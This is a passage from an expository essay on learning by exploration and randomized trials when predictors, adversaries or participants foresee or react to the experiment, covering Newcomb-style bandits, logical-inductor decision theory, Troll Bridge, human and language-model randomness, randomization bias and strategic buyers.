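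An agent that finds out afterwards what was in the closed box can calculate q. The box is full in a fraction q + (1 − q)p of one-boxing rounds and (1 − q)p of two-boxing rounds, so the difference between the two fractions is q. For the predictor that is right nine times out of ten, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This lowers the measured advantage to 5 − 8 = −3, and adding back the 8 gives the act effect of 5. An agent that never sees inside the box could instead use two sources of randomness, publishing the seed of one and hiding the seed of the other. If the predictor uses the published seed, the agent will measure −5 in rounds with public draws and 5 in rounds with hidden draws.

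Foreseen draws reveal the policy effect here only because the predictor treats a single foreseen action as it would a habit, which real predictors may not do. If a car displayed a sign saying it would drive carefully today, some drivers might cut it off, but they would not develop the habits they would have if every such car were always careful.

A predictor that foresees exploration can also prevent the agent from trying an action. In the puzzle *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a driver rescues someone from the desert only if the driver predicts that the person will pay on reaching town. The online post *stuck exploration* considers a repeated version in which the predictor is perfect and the agent has to learn from experience. Whenever the agent would explore by not paying, the driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent therefore never observes what happens when it reaches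 town and keeps its money.

### An adversary that knows the random bits

Agents also randomize to keep others from exploiting them, but this fails if others can foresee the draws. In Death in Damascus, an agent who tosses a fair coin earns 5 a round against a Death who knows only the odds, but 0 against a Death who foresees the toss.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (1994). An *online algorithm* must answer each request before it sees the next one. For example, suppose a computer keeps K pages of data in fast memory. When a program needs a page that is not there, the computer must fetch it and remove another. The *competitive ratio* compares the number of fetches, in the worst case, with the fewest possible if all the requests were known in advance.

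An adversary can force a deterministic rule to a ratio of at least K by always requesting the page that the rule has just removed. A randomized rule can achieve 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K if the adversary knows the rule but must choose all its requests before the rule makes any random draws. When K is 100, randomizing reduces the ratio from 100 to about 5.2.

Ben-David and colleagues then consider an adversary that sees each answer before making the next request, and works out its own optimal answers at the end. They prove that if a randomized algorithm guarantees some ratio against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm guarantees the same ratio. They treat the problem as a game in which either the adversary or the algorithm must have a winning strategy. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so a strategy that defeats every deterministic algorithm would defeat every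 randomized one too. If some randomized algorithm keeps the guarantee, the adversary has no such strategy, so the algorithm's side must have a winning strategy, which is deterministic.

This adversary sees past draws but not future ones. Randomizing is no more useful against an adversary that knows all the random bits in advance. Each possible string of bits turns the algorithm into a deterministic one. If every one of these deterministic algorithms had a weakness, the adversary could read the bits and exploit it every time, and the randomized algorithm would fail too. So if the randomized algorithm has a guarantee, at least one string gives a deterministic algorithm with the same guarantee, and the agent might as well always use that string. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) shows that the theorem of Ben-David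 and colleagues need not hold for distributed algorithms, which run on several computers at once.

The theorem concerns how much an agent can earn by randomizing. When the predictor in the two-box bandit foresees every draw, no random policy earns more than always one-boxing. But an agent that does not know this yet can still learn it by choosing at random for a while.

### Actions that a reasoner never takes

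An agent may also work out the consequences of its actions by reasoning. Researchers study this with *logical inductors*, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs called *traders* buy and sell bets on statements. The bets pay out once somebody proves or disproves the statement, and their prices serve as probabilities. By definition, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The output of a computer program is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can also assign probabilities to the actions of an agent that consults it.

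Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) uses the *5-and-10 problem* to show how such an agent can go wrong. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of the number it takes. It uses the inductor to estimate its expected utility given each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent may take 5 forever, even though it should obviously take 10.

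Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent's utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and about 0 if the agent takes 10. Its wealth moves the prices, so the agent adopts these estimates and takes 5. The trader's bet about 5 is correct, and its bet about 10 is void because the agent did not take 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

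The definition of conditional expectation explains why nothing corrects the mistake:

E[U | A = 10] = E[U · 1{A = 10}] / P(A = 10)

U is the utility, A is the agent's action, and 1{A = 10} equals 1 if the agent takes 10 and 0 otherwise. As the probability of taking 10 approaches zero, the numerator and the denominator approach zero, and their ratio can be anything. This is the same positivity problem as in randomized trials.

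Exploration solves this problem. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor gives a probability below some small ε, and otherwise takes the action that looks better. The inductor cannot keep giving 10 a probability below ε, because the agent would then take 10 and other traders who had bet on it would profit. So the agent keeps taking 10 occasionally, and the rich trader loses money each time. In the long run, the agent takes 10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. The agent can explore without flipping a coin because the inductor cannot predict exactly when its own probabilities will fall below ε.

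One drawback is that the agent keeps trying bad actions, which Garrabrant notes could be disastrous. The agent can reduce this problem by exploring less over time, as long as it doesn't cut back too quickly. *Density zero exploration* (2017), a post based on another of Garrabrant's ideas, works out how quickly it can cut back. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n, it will explore only once on average over infinitely many rounds, and a rich trader can survive that. A probability of 1/n also falls to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million rounds.

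Even this schedule fails if some rounds matter more than others. A trader that bets only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on faces one exploration on average, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The post therefore constructs a schedule that explores infinitely often within every set of rounds that an efficient program could select. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) notes that the obvious proof fails if feedback on whether the agent explored reaches the market too slowly. A later note on the same post resolves this by assuming reasonably quick feedback in some rounds.

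### Noise that an equally capable predictor cannot foresee

Garrabrant has a more serious objection to exploration. Suppose the agent receives the number it takes, plus a bonus of up to 100 that grows with the probability the predictor assigned to its taking 5. An agent that always took 5 would get 105 if the predictor was certain it would do so, while an agent that always took 10 would get about 10.

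The predictor in this example is no more powerful than the agent and has the same information, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. In any round, the bonus is the same whichever action the agent takes, and taking 10 earns 5 more. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and misses almost all of the bonus. This corresponds to q = 0, where exploration measures the act effect.

A much more powerful predictor could calculate when the agent will explore, since the exploration is only pseudorandom. The agent would then get the bonus when it explores by taking 5. So even with the same exploration rule, whether the agent learns to take 5 or 10 could depend on the predictor's computing power.

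Garrabrant describes a similar failure in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent faces a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent does not foresee this and still cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects as well.

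### Predictable exploration

Abram Demski responded in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) by proposing to let others foresee the exploration. The agent would then learn what happens when it reliably takes an action. In the example with the bonus, it would discover that taking 5 is better. Demski pointed out two difficulties with this approach.

The agent's own reasoner may also foresee the exploration. If the agent already knows that it will take 5 in this round, it assigns negligible probability to taking 10, so its beliefs about what would happen if it took 10 are again unconstrained.

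The other difficulty arises in games, where players who foresee an action can exploit it. If the agent predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player can defect, so the agent will probably learn to defect. The agent also wouldn't learn the value of being unpredictable from such trials. If Death foresaw each trial, the man in Damascus would learn that both cities earn him nothing, but not that choosing by a coin toss Death can't foresee earns 5.

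Demski's answer for games is to explore over policies instead of actions. One example is NicerBot, a policy that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the agent's estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If the other player cooperates with probability c and the agent estimates this correctly, NicerBot cooperates with probability c + ε, and the other player earns

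3(c + ε) − c = 2c + 3ε

as long as c + ε is not above 1. The other player therefore gains by cooperating more. If that player can see when the agent is trying out NicerBot, it should cooperate in those rounds, and the agent learns that NicerBot works well.

Demski acknowledges that this will not work with every opponent. Agents that treat NicerBot's estimate as already settled will defect against it. A more sophisticated opponent may defect on purpose until NicerBot tries a policy that cooperates even more, since the opponent's responses determine what NicerBot learns.

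Demski deals with the agent's own foresight by letting an earlier state of the reasoner make the choice. This earlier state, which has to learn from the exploration, has done less thinking and cannot predict it, so its conditional beliefs are well defined. The other players, whose responses the agent wants to learn about, have thought for longer and can predict the exploration.

Demski worked this out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent will eventually run its reasoner for n steps. It stops first at a much earlier step m = f(n), for example m = log n, and chooses

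π* = the policy π with the highest Eₘ[U | π]

Eₘ is the expectation under the reasoner's beliefs at step m. The agent then runs the reasoner to step n and uses the improved beliefs as π* specifies. In some rounds, it instead picks the policy at random, in a way that the reasoner cannot predict at step m.

This method solves the 5-and-10 problem because the agent eventually tries every policy. It also solves a version of Newcomb's problem called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out what the predictor has put in the box. An agent that did this before deciding would see that the contents are fixed and take both boxes. Demski's agent chooses its policy before it has worked out the contents, and the predictor has enough time to repeat the computation behind that early choice. The agent therefore learns to one-box, and the predictor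 fills the box.

If the predictor fills the box for any agent that is at least 95% likely to one-box, Demski's agent can one-box just over 95% of the time. With the amounts in the two-box bandit, it would earn about 10.25 a round, slightly more than if it always one-boxed.

The result depends on choosing the right f. With m = log n, an agent that reasons for a million steps would choose its policy from its beliefs after about 14 steps, which may be nonsense. If it waits too long, it will already know what is in the box. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose between these risks. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto argues that no general solution exists, because it would require knowing in advance which information the agent should take into account. Demski also thinks the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll punishes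 exploration itself.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) returned to this problem in the case where the agent itself can foresee its exploration. If an early stage of the agent's reasoning decides whether to explore, later stages may know what it decided. An agent that ignores its later observations still has well-defined beliefs about every action, but it loses whatever else it could have learned from them. If it uses those observations, it knows that it will not take some actions, and it is unclear how it should evaluate them.

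In the discussion below that post, one commenter said exploration is a hack because a good decision should not require occasional mistakes. The commenter suggested instead using an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do before it has finished thinking. Another pointed out that exploration has a clear purpose in a repeated bandit, where it provides information for later rounds. It is a hack only in one-off decisions, where it only serves to make beliefs about other actions well defined.

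In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried to do without exploration by asking the traders for a separate prediction for each possible action. The market scores only their predictions for the action the agent takes. Benson-Tilsen expects false beliefs about the other actions to persist, since no trader loses money on them.

### How predictable are people and animals?

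If an agent has no random number generator, how well others can foresee its choices depends on how randomly it can act by itself. We can measure this with *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each choose one of two options at the same time. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If an opponent foresees a share q of a player's choices and guesses the rest, the player wins (1 − q)/2 of the rounds. So if the player wins 45% of the rounds, that opponent foresees a tenth of the player's choices (q = 0.1). An opponent that looked for other patterns might foresee more.

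*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* analyses more than 268,000 rounds in which three monkeys played against computers that searched the monkeys' records for patterns. The monkeys also played against a computer that chose at random, where even a monkey that always picked the same target would be rewarded half the time. Daeyeol Lee's laboratory, which devised these opponents, reported in 2004 that monkeys favoured one target against the random computer and became less predictable when the computer exploited patterns in their choices, though some patterns remained.

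People are also fairly predictable. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a consensus that people's choices usually follow systematic patterns that others could use to predict them. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* describes one such pattern, which is that people switch between options too often. If someone switched in 60% of rounds instead of 50%, an opponent who always expected a switch would be right 60% of the time, which corresponds to a q of 0.2. That person would measure two-boxing's advantage as 3 instead of 5 in the two-box bandit, and would measure an advantage of $199,000 for one-boxing with the sums in Newcomb's problem.

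In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) found the same departures from randomness when people had to produce outcomes with unequal or newly learned probabilities. They argue that people trying to be random use a general mental process that moves from one possibility to others nearby, rather than simply suppressing habits.

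However, *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* found that people playing simple games chose roughly at random as a group, apart from slight preferences for certain items, even when their opponent did not try to exploit them. But Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, notes that average choices in laboratory games are often close to the ideal mixture while individual players depart from it. A predictor that faces one person repeatedly can exploit that person's pattern even if the group's average looks random. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to the ideal.

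### Language models asked to randomize

Language models can be bad at making random choices, even though they generate text by drawing each word or piece of a word at random. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to output "1" with a probability of 45% and "0" otherwise. In 100 trials, it output "1" twice. Even when the requested probability was 49%, the output was "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature, which makes the draws more varied, had almost no effect, and seven other models behaved similarly.

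Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) examined a model's internal probabilities in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. In a choice with target probabilities of 70% and 30%, the model favoured one answer by a factor of about 670 before it received any instruction about the probabilities, and by a factor of about 2.5 million with the instruction.

Newer models have the same problem. Foster tested six models released in 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models reasoned before answering and the requested probabilities were unequal, they chose the less likely option in only 52 of 14,400 replies, compared with about 2,500 if they had followed the instructions. A company that told such a model in separate conversations to try an unusual action 10% of the time would therefore collect almost no data on that action.

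Showing the models their earlier choices made the proportions more accurate in some cases but created new patterns. Foster had them choose between two options ten times in a row, with equal probabilities. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each option exactly five times, whereas random choices would do this in only about 12 of 48. Anyone who knew this pattern and saw the first nine choices could predict the tenth.

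The models also have to recognize when they should randomize. Foster used a version of matching pennies in which the player who wants to match earns up to four times as much for matching on one option as on the other. This player should still choose each option half the time, because an opponent could exploit any preference. When the difference was greatest, the models chose the more rewarding option in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. In many of their explanations, the models correctly calculated the ideal mixture but still argued for a single action. Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found that prompts could get stronger models to randomize more, but even these models stopped randomizing against weaker opponents.

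Researchers have tried to get models to make random choices themselves. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba had a model write a random-looking string of characters and derive its choice from the string. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favour certain characters in such strings, which distorts the choices. It proposes comparing two strings so that their biases offset each other. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that gave models 448 random processes to imitate and compared 100 answers for each with the correct distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the tasks.

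An external random number generator works much better. When Foster's models had access to one, they chose the less likely option 2,522 times, close to the roughly 2,500 the instructions called for. But in the game, using the generator was optional, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal. An opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than it should against four of the six models. Foster suggests that where the right probabilities are known, users should specify them and supply the generator, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to randomize.

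## When others respond to the experiment itself

Nozick's being leaves the second box empty for anyone it expects to decide at random, either by tossing a coin or by basing the choice on whether the next thing they see is blue.

Suppose the predictor in the two-box bandit follows this rule. Nothing changes for an agent that always takes the same action, which earns 10 a round from one-boxing or 5 from two-boxing. But the closed box is now empty for every agent that randomizes, so one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 5. A policy that one-boxes with probability p is then worth

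V = 5(1 − p) for 0 < p < 1

An agent that one-boxes 99% of the time earns 0.05 a round, while one that always one-boxes earns 10. A random experiment still gives the correct act effect of 5. But an agent that compared only random policies would conclude that it should one-box as rarely as possible, and if it never stops exploring, it cannot discover that always one-boxing earns more. To find that out, it would have to follow each fixed rule for a while. It could not choose its one-boxing months by coin toss, since a strict being would count that as randomizing too. A fixed timetable would avoid the penalty, but anything else that changed on the same timetable could distort the comparison.

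### Troll Bridge

In the problem *Troll Bridge*, a troll reacts to the agent's reason for acting. The online essay *Musings on Exploration* gives a simple version. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses as an exploratory step, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent might pick an action at random in a tenth of rounds and otherwise take the action with the higher estimated reward. If its first estimate for crossing is below 0.5, it crosses only in the random rounds. It gets 0 each time, so its estimate falls further and it never crosses on purpose, although doing so would earn it twice as much as staying. A randomized trial would mislead it in the same way, with an average reward of 0 for crossing and 0.5 for staying.

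If the agent's first estimate for crossing is high, it does well. It crosses on purpose in 90% of rounds and while exploring in 5%, so its average reward from crossing is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, which is high enough for it to keep crossing. The two agents face the same troll and explore equally often, but they end up with opposite beliefs because their first estimates differed.

In the two-box bandit, the reward depends on the action and the policy. Here it also depends on whether the agent took the action deliberately or to explore. An exploratory crossing earns 0.5 less than staying, but a policy of always crossing deliberately earns 0.5 more than a policy of always staying. An agent could try to distinguish these effects by recording whether each crossing was exploratory or deliberate. That would work for the optimistic agent, but the pessimistic one has no deliberate crossings to record.

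Other methods of exploration have the same weakness. Some algorithms add a bonus to an action's estimated reward for the information it would bring, and *Musings on Exploration* describes a troll that blows up the bridge whenever this bonus is large. The essay suggests that Thompson sampling might be an exception because it has no separate exploration step. A commenter objected that it still picks its beliefs at random, and the author replied with a troll that blows up the bridge when the agent ranks another action above crossing. People might also fail if the troll reacted to their thought that it would be interesting to try something unusual.

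The essay concludes that Troll Bridge is unfair because the agent is faulted for not learning what randomized trials would show, when the problem prevents it from running them. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithms, but people with something to gain could behave like the troll. Suppose a shop tries lower prices in a few towns, and a rival notices the test and floods those towns with vouchers. The shop will conclude that lower prices attract few customers, even if the rival could not afford to do the same everywhere.

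The essay raises a different objection to exploration steps, Garrabrant's point that trying bad actions could be disastrous. It recommends exploring only when the agent expects the value of the information to outweigh the losses from exploring and does not expect to do permanent harm, and asking a human in doubtful cases. That would make exploration safer, but a troll that reacts to the value of information could still prevent the agent from learning to cross.

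### An agent that can prove the bridge will blow up

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that relies on proofs instead of trials to decide whether to cross a bridge. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I cross, I get 10" in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It gets 0 for staying and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The troll wants to punish crossing for a bad reason, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that crossing is wise.

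Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. However, it can prove P, the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The proof uses Löb's theorem, according to which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

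1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0. The system therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, which together imply that the agent does not cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and the system can prove this as well by following the agent's program step by step. The system is therefore inconsistent.
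4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds this proof and so never crosses. That makes P true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. The agent's mistake is treating P as a forecast of what crossing would do.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, because the agent seems to reason as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that risking the queen would force checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only bad players risk their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move must therefore be a mistake. He does not blame the agent for refusing to cross, since an agent that insists on proof cannot establish that the bridge is safe.

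One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain words: it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and hence that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. The same commenter argued that players whose skill varies from day to day might be right to avoid moves that tempt them on bad days. Demski conceded this but maintained that the reasoning is bad if the player calls the move stupid only because they expect later mistakes, and expects the mistakes only because the move is stupid.

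Another commenter distinguished between the agent and an observer who knows its program. An observer who sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. Glymour and Meek applied this distinction, between conditioning on an act and intervening to bring it about, to Newcomb's problem.

The agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend if it can take risks. Demski considers an agent that uses probabilities and follows the *chicken rule*, which makes it take any action it assigns a probability of zero. Like exploration in logical inductors, the rule keeps the agent's beliefs about every action well defined. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is what made the agent cross. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of this, crossing should have an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 =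 9.8. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that the payoff of crossing is −10. It would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

Experience may not help such an agent. Demski, who leaves out the details of the proof, says that an exploring agent that consults a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he uses this to distinguish the logical problem from the simpler one about exploration, in which an ordinary trial-and-error learner fails only if it starts out pessimistic. The agent that reasons logically refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

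### Proposed escapes

The agent could drop the chicken rule, but then it could reject a good action simply because it had proved that it would not take that action, much like the agent that took 5 forever in the 5-and-10 problem.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent stop thinking when it notices a dangerous line of thought, or return to its earlier beliefs. Demski replied that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs were reliable. Returning to earlier beliefs can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose someone rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has ever realized that this scheme exists. An agent that realizes this and then forgets it no longer knows which action to take, and still gets the punishment.

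The agent could also follow its proofs less strictly, so that it would remain uncertain whether crossing is bad even after proving that it is. This can block the argument, but Demski finds it unprincipled because improving the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

Demski prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to, and keeps these expectations separate from what it can derive by supposing that it acts. If the agent has crossed many similar bridges safely, it expects 10 from crossing. Even if it found a proof that crossing yields −10, it would still expect 10 and cross. Step 2 of the argument then fails, because the agent could cross without having proved anything good about crossing. So the agent never finds the harmful proof, and its two kinds of expectation agree in practice. He argues that they have to agree, because otherwise someone could offer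 the agent a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. He had not yet worked out a theory that guarantees this agreement.

This solution relies on a record of deliberate crossings. If the troll also punishes agents that cross without a history of successful crossings, no agent can build up such a history. Demski considers that version uninteresting because the agent could not do any better.

### Trials that change who takes part

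People can react to an experiment by staying out of it. Heckman (2020), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, updates a 1992 paper on this problem, which he calls *randomization bias*. Suppose researchers want to know how much a job-training programme helps the people who take it. They let the training centre choose suitable applicants as usual, then admit some at random and turn the others away. The comparison shows the effect on the programme's usual trainees only if the lottery has not changed who applies and whom the centre selects. In Heckman's notation, this assumption is

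Pr(D = 1 | c) = Pr(D* = 1 | c, p)

Here D = 1 for people who would take part without an experiment, D* = 1 for those who enter the lottery, c stands for the characteristics of the person and the centre, and p is the probability of admission. The assumption is safe for the farm experiments in which Ronald Fisher developed randomized trials, because the chance of receiving fertilizer does not affect a plot of land. But people who have to plan ahead might not apply for an uncertain place. A centre that has to turn applicants away must also recruit more applicants, and may have to accept people it would normally reject.

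Suppose that training raises the yearly earnings of half the usual trainees by $3,000 and those of the other half by $1,000. The first group would have to give up a job to attend, so they won't enter a trial that offers only a 50% chance of a place. The usual average gain is $2,000, but the trial will show $1,000. Randomization makes that estimate valid for the people who entered the lottery, but they don't include the half who gain more. Heckman notes that the bias disappears if everyone gains the same amount, or if people's individual gains do not influence who takes part, for example because nobody can foresee them.

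Institutions can react strongly to an experiment. When evaluators of a large American training programme under the Job Training Partnership Act asked local centres to take part, more than 90% refused. The government paid the centres partly according to how well their trainees did afterwards. Of 228 local agencies, 61.8% raised ethical or public-relations concerns about random assignment, 47.8% feared that a control group would make it harder to meet recruitment goals, and 25.4% worried about their performance standards.

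To persuade some centres, the evaluators reduced the share of applicants turned away from a half to as little as a sixth and increased the compensation sevenfold. Turning away fewer applicants makes the lottery less disruptive but the control group smaller. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, an experiment that turns away a sixth of applicants needs 1.8 times as many people to be as precise as one that turns away half. The centres that agreed were probably those that expected the least disruption, so their results may not apply to the others.

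Heckman also cites medical examples. In one study of children with a disease, 4% of parents refused to join a part without random assignment, while 34% of a subsample of the same parents refused a randomized part, although its treatments were no more threatening. In a study of cirrhosis, patients randomly assigned to the control group died much less often than patients who had refused to join the trial, although both groups got the same care. The people who agreed to randomization therefore differed from those who refused.

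A British experiment allowed a more direct measurement. The Employment Retention and Advancement programme offered people temporary support once they had found work. *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment* (Sianesi, 2012) reports that the trial included 16,000 people in six districts but missed 26.6% of those who were eligible. Some had refused random assignment, and others had not entered it for other reasons. In *Evidence of randomisation bias in a large-scale social experiment* (2017), Sianesi estimated how the experiment had changed participation and proposed a way to check whether the trial's results represented the people who would have taken part without random assignment.

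These figures show that randomization can change participation a great deal. They do not measure the error in the estimated benefits, which depends on how much the missing people would have gained. If a programme always admits people by lottery, the lottery causes no bias, because it is part of how the programme normally operates.

### Trials in which the odds change behaviour

Even when the same people take part, they may behave differently depending on how likely they think they are to receive the treatment. In a *blind* trial, patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they usually know the odds. Someone who thinks they are probably taking the drug may feel better for that reason alone, or change their diet or exercise habits.

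Malani (2006), in *Identifying Placebo Effects with Data from Clinical Trials*, proposed a test for the effects of such beliefs. The test compares patients who received the drug in trials with different odds of receiving it, rather than comparing the drug with the placebo in one trial. If optimism helps, patients in trials with better odds should do better on the same drug. Data from more than 200 trials of anti-ulcer drugs show this pattern. For one class of these drugs, which includes Zantac, the placebo effect was half as large as the physiological effect.

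Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, study treatments that work better when patients also change their behaviour. They show that a trial that gives every patient the same probability of treatment is poorly suited to measuring this extra benefit, because all of them have the same reason to change. They propose methods that use different probabilities and apply them in a meta-analysis of blind trials.

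A trial can randomize the probability itself. Suppose researchers first assign each patient at random to a group with a 25% or a 75% chance of getting the drug, and tell patients which group they are in. They then decide by lottery who gets the drug within each group. The invented numbers below show the share of patients who recover:

| Chance of getting the drug | Placebo | Drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
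| 25% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 75% | 34% | 60% | 26 points |

Patients in the same row have the same expectations, so the difference between placebo and drug is the drug's effect given those expectations. Patients in the same column took the same pill, so the difference between the rows is the effect of expectations. Better odds add 4 points for patients on the placebo and 20 points for patients on the drug. The extra 16 points come from combining the drug with the behaviour that better odds encourage. Malani's test would detect the 20 points, but separating them into 4 and 16 requires the placebo groups.

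In the notation used for the two-box bandit, the treatment is the action, the probability of treatment is the policy, and each recovery rate is a value of R(a,π). The differences within the rows are act effects. If recovery rates change linearly with the probability of treatment, then in an ordinary trial with a 50% chance of treatment, 50% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients would recover, a difference of 18 points. But a health service might want to compare prescribing the drug to everyone with prescribing it to no one. On the same assumption, 70% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug and 28% if no one did. The policy effect is therefore 42 points, more than twice the difference in the trial.

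Comparing separate trials, as Malani did, is easier than running a new one, but trials with different odds of treatment may also differ in other ways. For example, better odds may attract different patients, which is randomization bias again. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each patient's odds after the patient has agreed to take part.

The method also requires patients to believe the odds and to learn nothing more about which treatment they are getting. Heckman says that some people in AIDS trials had their pills analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo, and were likely to drop out or look for other drugs if they were. These patients respond to their actual treatment instead of the odds, so the difference within a row no longer shows the effect of the drug alone.

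### Buyers who mislead a seller

Some people can gain by deliberately misleading a learner. Several readers who wrote to Gardner about Newcomb's problem planned to mislead the being. If it made its prediction after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try hard to decide on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick thought they underestimated the being, but the plan can work against a less perceptive learner.

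Suppose a buyer wants one item a day and values each at 8. The seller doesn't know this and asks for 6 on the first day. The seller will keep charging 6 if the buyer accepts, but will charge 2 from then on if the buyer refuses. An honest buyer accepts and gains 2 a day, or 60 over thirty days. A buyer who refuses gains nothing on the first day and 6 a day after that, or 174 in total. The seller records the same refusal it would have recorded from a buyer who values the item at 4.

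In 2013, Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed proved that no pricing algorithm can reliably overcome this problem if the buyer knows the algorithm and cares as much about later rounds as about the present one. They measured the seller's regret, which here is the revenue it loses compared with charging the buyer's full value in every round. For every algorithm, there is some buyer against whom regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

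We can see why with two possible buyers, one who values the item at 4 and one who values it at 8. To do well against the first, the seller must sell in nearly every round at a price close to 4. But the second buyer can act exactly as the first would and gain about 4 a round. The second buyer won't accept less than that, so the seller earns at most about 4 a round from them instead of 8. A seller that refuses to go below 8 avoids this loss but earns nothing from the first buyer.

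Amin and his co-authors also found algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the buyer is impatient and the seller is not. Suppose the buyer counts a gain in the next round as worth only γ times as much as the same gain now, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the example, refusing costs 2 on the first day and adds 4 on every later day. If the buyer expects to keep buying indefinitely, refusing pays only if

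4γ/(1 − γ) > 2

This is true whenever γ is above 1/3, so only a very impatient buyer would answer honestly here. But the buyer's total gain from misleading the seller is now limited, however many rounds follow, and the seller can reduce it further.

One way is to react slowly. Suppose the seller keeps the price at 6 for D days whatever happens, and only then lets the buyer's first answer determine the price. Refusing on the first day still costs the buyer 2, but the benefit starts D days later, so on the first day it is worth only 4γᴰ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this is 36 with a delay of one day and about 1.9 with a delay of 29 days, so with the longer delay the buyer does better by accepting. A more patient buyer with a γ of 0.99 would answer honestly only if the delay was at least 528 days, and no delay would work on a buyer who doesn't discount the future.

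Buyers who value the item at only slightly more than 6 would still refuse, because refusing costs them almost nothing. With a γ of 0.9 and a delay of 60 days, only buyers whose value is within about 0.07 of the price would do this. The seller therefore needs a learning method that tolerates small errors in the answers. In 2022, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues developed this combination of slow reactions and error-tolerant learning into a general approach, with pricing as one application.

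The seller could also wait for many refusals in a row before lowering the price. If it took 11 refusals, a buyer with a γ of 0.9 would no longer gain by pretending. But the seller would then sell nothing for 11 days to a buyer who really cannot afford 6. Slow reactions also make the experiment longer, since a seller that waits 60 days for each answer to take effect needs 600 days to test ten prices one after another.

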